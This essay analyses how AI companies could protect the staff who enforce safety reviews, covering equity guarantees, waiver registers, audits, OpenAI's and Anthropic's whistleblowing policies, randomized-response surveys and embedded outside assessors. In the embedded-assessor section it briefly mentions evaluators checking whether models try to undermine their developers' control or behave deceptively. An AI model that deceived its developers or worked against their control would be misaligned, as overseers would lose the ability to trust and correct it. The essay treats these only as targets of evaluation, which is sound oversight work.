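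The company could promise that part of an enforcer's equity will keep vesting if it dismisses her, unless an independent panel finds serious misconduct. Suppose an employee has $2 million of unsold equity and would stop speaking up once the risk of losing it passed 2.5%. If the company guaranteed half of that equity, she would keep speaking up until the risk of losing the rest reached 5%.

### Recording exemptions and looking for missing ones

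A register of exemptions lists all of a company's written waivers. The executive who wants a waiver, rather than the reviewer, should sign it. The reviewer can then avoid a personal quarrel by telling the executive that she has no power to waive a safety test, but that he can if he signs the waiver.

Waivers of safety rules can become routine, as they did at NASA before the Challenger disaster, so each one should expire. If an executive wants to waive the same rule for the same project again, the decision could go to the board. Directors should also see the full list of waivers regularly, because ten waivers for the same team may be a problem even if each looks reasonable by itself.

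OpenAI and Anthropic require public notice and board approval for some formal exceptions, but these steps would not record that a particular team had skipped a particular test.

A register also misses any exemption that nobody admits to. Internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to senior management, can look for these by comparing the lists of launches and completed reviews, without waiting for anyone to complain.

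Which launches an auditor checks affects how many skipped reviews the audit finds. Suppose a company had 20 launches and skipped the reviews of the three largest. An auditor who checks five launches at random has a 60% chance of finding at least one skipped review, while one who checks the five largest finds all three.

According to Schuett, most listed companies already use the Three Lines Model, which includes internal audit. A zero in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues therefore means only that a company's safety framework gives auditors no stated role, and the company may still have them. Extending existing auditors' work to safety policy may be easier than setting up a new audit team.

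Schuett also proposes auditors as a contact point for whistleblowers, and cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and checking financial accounts is easier than judging whether a test would have revealed a dangerous ability. Schuett warns that audits slow work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on how good the individual auditors are.

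### Sharing the blame for a refusal

If three reviewers decide together and keep their votes private, an angry engineer doesn't know which of them to blame. In the earlier example, a reviewer gains 8 points from blocking a launch and loses 2 for each hostile colleague. Six hostile colleagues would leave her 4 points worse off, so she would give in. If a panel of three shared that hostility equally, each member would face two hostile colleagues and come out 4 points ahead.

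A panel protects its members only if their colleagues' hostility is split among them. If all six colleagues are as cold to each member as they would have been to a single reviewer, the panel protects nobody, although its members are less isolated.

The company should also prevent product teams from choosing their reviewers. In Reuben and Stephenson's experiment, groups that could choose their members tended to shut out people who had reported lies. Assigning reviewers at random would stop a team from shutting out a strict reviewer in the same way.

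OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already makes decisions jointly and rotates its members. But the leadership decides who gets another term, so it can quietly drop someone who objects too often. If members instead served a longer, non-renewable term and could be removed early only with the board's consent, the leadership would lose that option and members would have less reason to please it.

Rotation has two other drawbacks. A reviewer who expects to return to a product team next year may go easy on her future manager, so it would be safer to move her between review teams. Reviewers also need time to learn the work, and a company that replaces them every year may end up with people who can't recognise a weak test.

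Anthropic concentrates more responsibility in one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, so colleagues who resent a decision know whom to blame. This probably does little harm to a co-founder such as Jared Kaplan, but it could hurt a salaried successor.

### What the companies' own policies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation to include cutting someone's responsibilities and a pattern of "intentionally isolating" them, so it covers much of what happens to enforcers short of dismissal. The policy applies to contractors as well as employees. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, but a bad appraisal is also a common way to punish someone. The policy does not specify who decides whether an appraisal was honest.

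OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may check 30 to 45 days after closing the case whether the person who complained has suffered for it.

When an employee escalates a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can then refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

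A skipped test could fall under OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns or its procedure for misconduct. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. A reviewer who can show that a test is missing, but not that anyone skipped it deliberately, may therefore be left with the safety-concern procedure, which has fewer promises.

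The policy also seems to be written for people who report concerns only occasionally. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels first, which enforcers do routinely as part of their work. Its ban on retaliation probably covers these routine objections, since it protects anyone who raises a concern in good faith. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that the policy protects reports even when making them is part of the job.

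AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of its kind published by any frontier AI company. OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy. Koch, who co-leads AIWI, later strongly criticised OpenAI for dismissing three safety researchers, so the praise probably doesn't reflect a bias towards the company.

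Besides its doubts about enforceability and independence, AIWI found that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. It also found that OpenAI does not commit to publishing how often people use the system or what happens to those who do.

The lack of an appeal matters most for enforcers, because Compliance may decide that the proper people have already considered their objection, and those people may be the executives who overruled it. AIWI noted that OpenAI may have better arrangements in practice than the policy describes, but employees can't rely on arrangements they don't know about.

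Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's behaviour.

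The officer who receives reports also approves releases, so a report that a release broke the policy could go to the person who approved it. To get the report sent to someone else, the reporter would have to recognise that conflict and accuse the officer. It would be safer to let people report directly to a director who has no part in releases.

Anthropic promised to monitor how its policy works and to have people inside and outside the company review it. AIWI believed this was the first such promise by a frontier AI company, but had not yet assessed the policy's quality.

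Less is public about other companies. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but had not published it, and Z.ai preferred not to answer. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their policies, AIWI reported. The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

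### What studies of reporting channels have found

A written policy does not guarantee a working reporting channel. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions and invented allegations of misconduct. About a fifth of the companies had obstacles to reporting, such as contact details that did not work.

An AI company could run Soltes's test on itself by having an auditor submit invented reports and time the replies. Soltes's callers had no jobs at those companies to lose, so the test can reveal a broken reporting channel but not whether the company punishes people who use it.

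*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses NAVEX's records of more than a million reports from staff at American companies. Companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more had fewer legal problems. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

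This does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-managed companies may have both staff who speak up and few legal problems. But it suggests that a high number of reports is not a bad sign. If one company has 10 violations and staff report eight, while another has 40 and staff report four, the second has half as many reports but four times as many violations.

A board that receives only the number of reports could draw the wrong conclusion. It also needs an estimate of how many problems go unreported, which usually requires a survey. But people who fear punishment may not answer a survey honestly either.

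### Adding noise to protect the person who answers

Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues tested a way around this problem at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023) describes their telephone survey, which asked workers whether their managers had threatened or harassed them. Some workers, chosen at random, answered in the ordinary way. For others, the researchers automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said, and told those workers they were doing this.

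Under ordinary questioning, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. With the new method, after correcting for the false complaints, those rates were about 14%, 6% and 7%, increases of 45%, 290% and 271%. Neither having interviewers build rapport with workers nor leaving the worker's team out of the record significantly increased reporting, so reassurance alone seems not to have been enough.

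The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an AI company asks 200 employees whether anyone has pressed them to approve something they thought broke a safety policy. Software records every "yes" as "yes", and also turns each "no" into "yes" with a probability of 20%. If *p* is the true share of "yes" answers, the recorded share is

*p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.80*p*.

If 36% of the records are "yes", the true share is (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 20%. That means 40 employees answered "yes" and the software added about 32 of the 72 recorded complaints, so a recorded "yes" is real only 56% of the time.

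An employee with a "yes" beside her name can therefore plausibly say that the software put it there. A manager who punished everyone with a recorded "yes" would also punish 32 people who had not complained. The protection is even stronger when real complaints are rare. If only 2% of employees had truly answered "yes", about 9% of the recorded "yes" answers would be real.

The company can still estimate how common the problem is, but less precisely. Because the software adds false complaints at random, it might add anywhere from about 22 to 42 instead of exactly 32, so the estimate would usually fall between 14% and 26%. That is precise enough to show a board that the company has a problem.

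The method fails in a team of three because the noise doesn't average out as it does with 200 people. Even if all three reviewers answered "no", the software would have a 49% chance of recording at least one "yes", so the board would learn almost nothing from the result.

The reviewers would not be safe either, because their manager knows them and may already suspect some of them. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular reviewer has complained, a recorded "yes" should raise that to 83%, which may be enough for a vindictive manager to retaliate. Repeating the survey with fresh noise would expose reviewers further, since somebody who always answers "no" has less than a 1% chance of being recorded as "yes" three times in a row.

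Adding random noise to people's answers protects them only if the answers are simple, such as yes or no. If someone reports that the cyberattack tests on a certain model were skipped, and only one person worked on those tests, readers can tell who wrote the report. Enforcers also usually sign their refusals, so their identities are already known. The method can help show whether enforcers across a company are under pressure, and the board could then send an auditor to look for the cause.

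### Outside assessors who can talk to staff

An outside assessor can listen to enforcers when executives and directors don't want to. How much this helps depends on whom the assessor may talk to and what it may publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. The disclosure lets readers take these restrictions into account, but they cannot know what, if anything, METR left out.

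On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would become "embedded assessors". According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

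The assessors will see unreleased models and some training records, but their contact with employees is limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee contacts Apollo and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

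Under that condition, the pilot gives enforcers little protection. A reviewer who thinks her managers are hiding a failed test can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless she is on the approved list, and the managers may have influenced who is on it.

Apollo also accepted limits on what it may publish. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

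The confirmation rule has a good purpose, because an employee can be mistaken and an assessor should not publish gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether an enforcer's account becomes public. The right to disclose a refusal is a useful check, though readers would not know whether OpenAI had refused because the account was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because they are voluntary and the partners are credible, but argued that the pilots fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had endorsed in September.

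Anthropic pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman did, according to Mowshowitz. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before Apollo's own pilot began, cautioned that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The most valuable change for enforcers would be to let any employee speak to an assessor without the company's knowledge, and to protect secrets by controlling what the assessor publishes.

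### Objections to protecting enforcers

Executives may fear that a reviewer with a secure job will refuse too often. She could share the blame for a disaster, but a needless two-week delay would not hurt her. To address this, the company can let the chief executive overrule her in writing on the same day, but not remove her for having refused.

The enforcer would then have little power to obstruct, and the company would have a record to judge her by. But that record takes a long time to become informative. Most risky launches turn out well, so she could look obstructive even though her warnings were sound.

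Protecting reviewers from dismissal could also keep bad ones in their jobs. European data-protection law partly addresses this problem. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and bars them from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing the job. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that member countries may protect these officers further, as long as an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to carry out the work can still be dismissed.

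An AI company could adopt the same principle, but someone would still have to judge whether an enforcer's work was bad or just unwelcome. Directors seldom have the technical knowledge to do this, and the executives who have it may want the model launched. The company could have a second reviewer repeat a sample of the enforcer's reviews without seeing her conclusions. This would expose gross incompetence, but it costs money, and two careful reviewers can disagree about the same model.

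The objection about secrets is more urgent, because a company that suspects a reviewer of leaking a model's design cannot wait for the next board meeting. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure and the use of unauthorised communication channels as misconduct that staff should report.

The company could suspend the reviewer's access at once and give the directors two weeks to decide whether to dismiss her. Leaving the decision to the directors might help the company too. OpenAI could have cited such a decision in its dispute with the three safety researchers, as some support for evidence it did not want to publish. But a suspension can have the same effect as a punishment, because a contested launch may go ahead while the reviewer is away. Her deputy would need the same powers in the meantime, and might hesitate to use them after seeing what happened to her.

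All these arrangements rely on a board that is willing to disagree with management. Directors may be reluctant to do so because they choose the chief executive, depend on executives for most of their information and may want the same product launched. A company can make disagreement more likely by appointing directors who own no shares and having them meet enforcers without executives in the room. Announcing the removal of a senior enforcer, as the Basel Committee recommends for banks, would also make it harder for directors to approve a removal carelessly.

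Independent directors may still lack the power to win a dispute. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A reviewer whose board will not or cannot help her can still go to a regulator, and OpenAI's policy lets her do so without telling the company first. But if the company punished her anyway, she might have to rely on whatever protection the law gives her.
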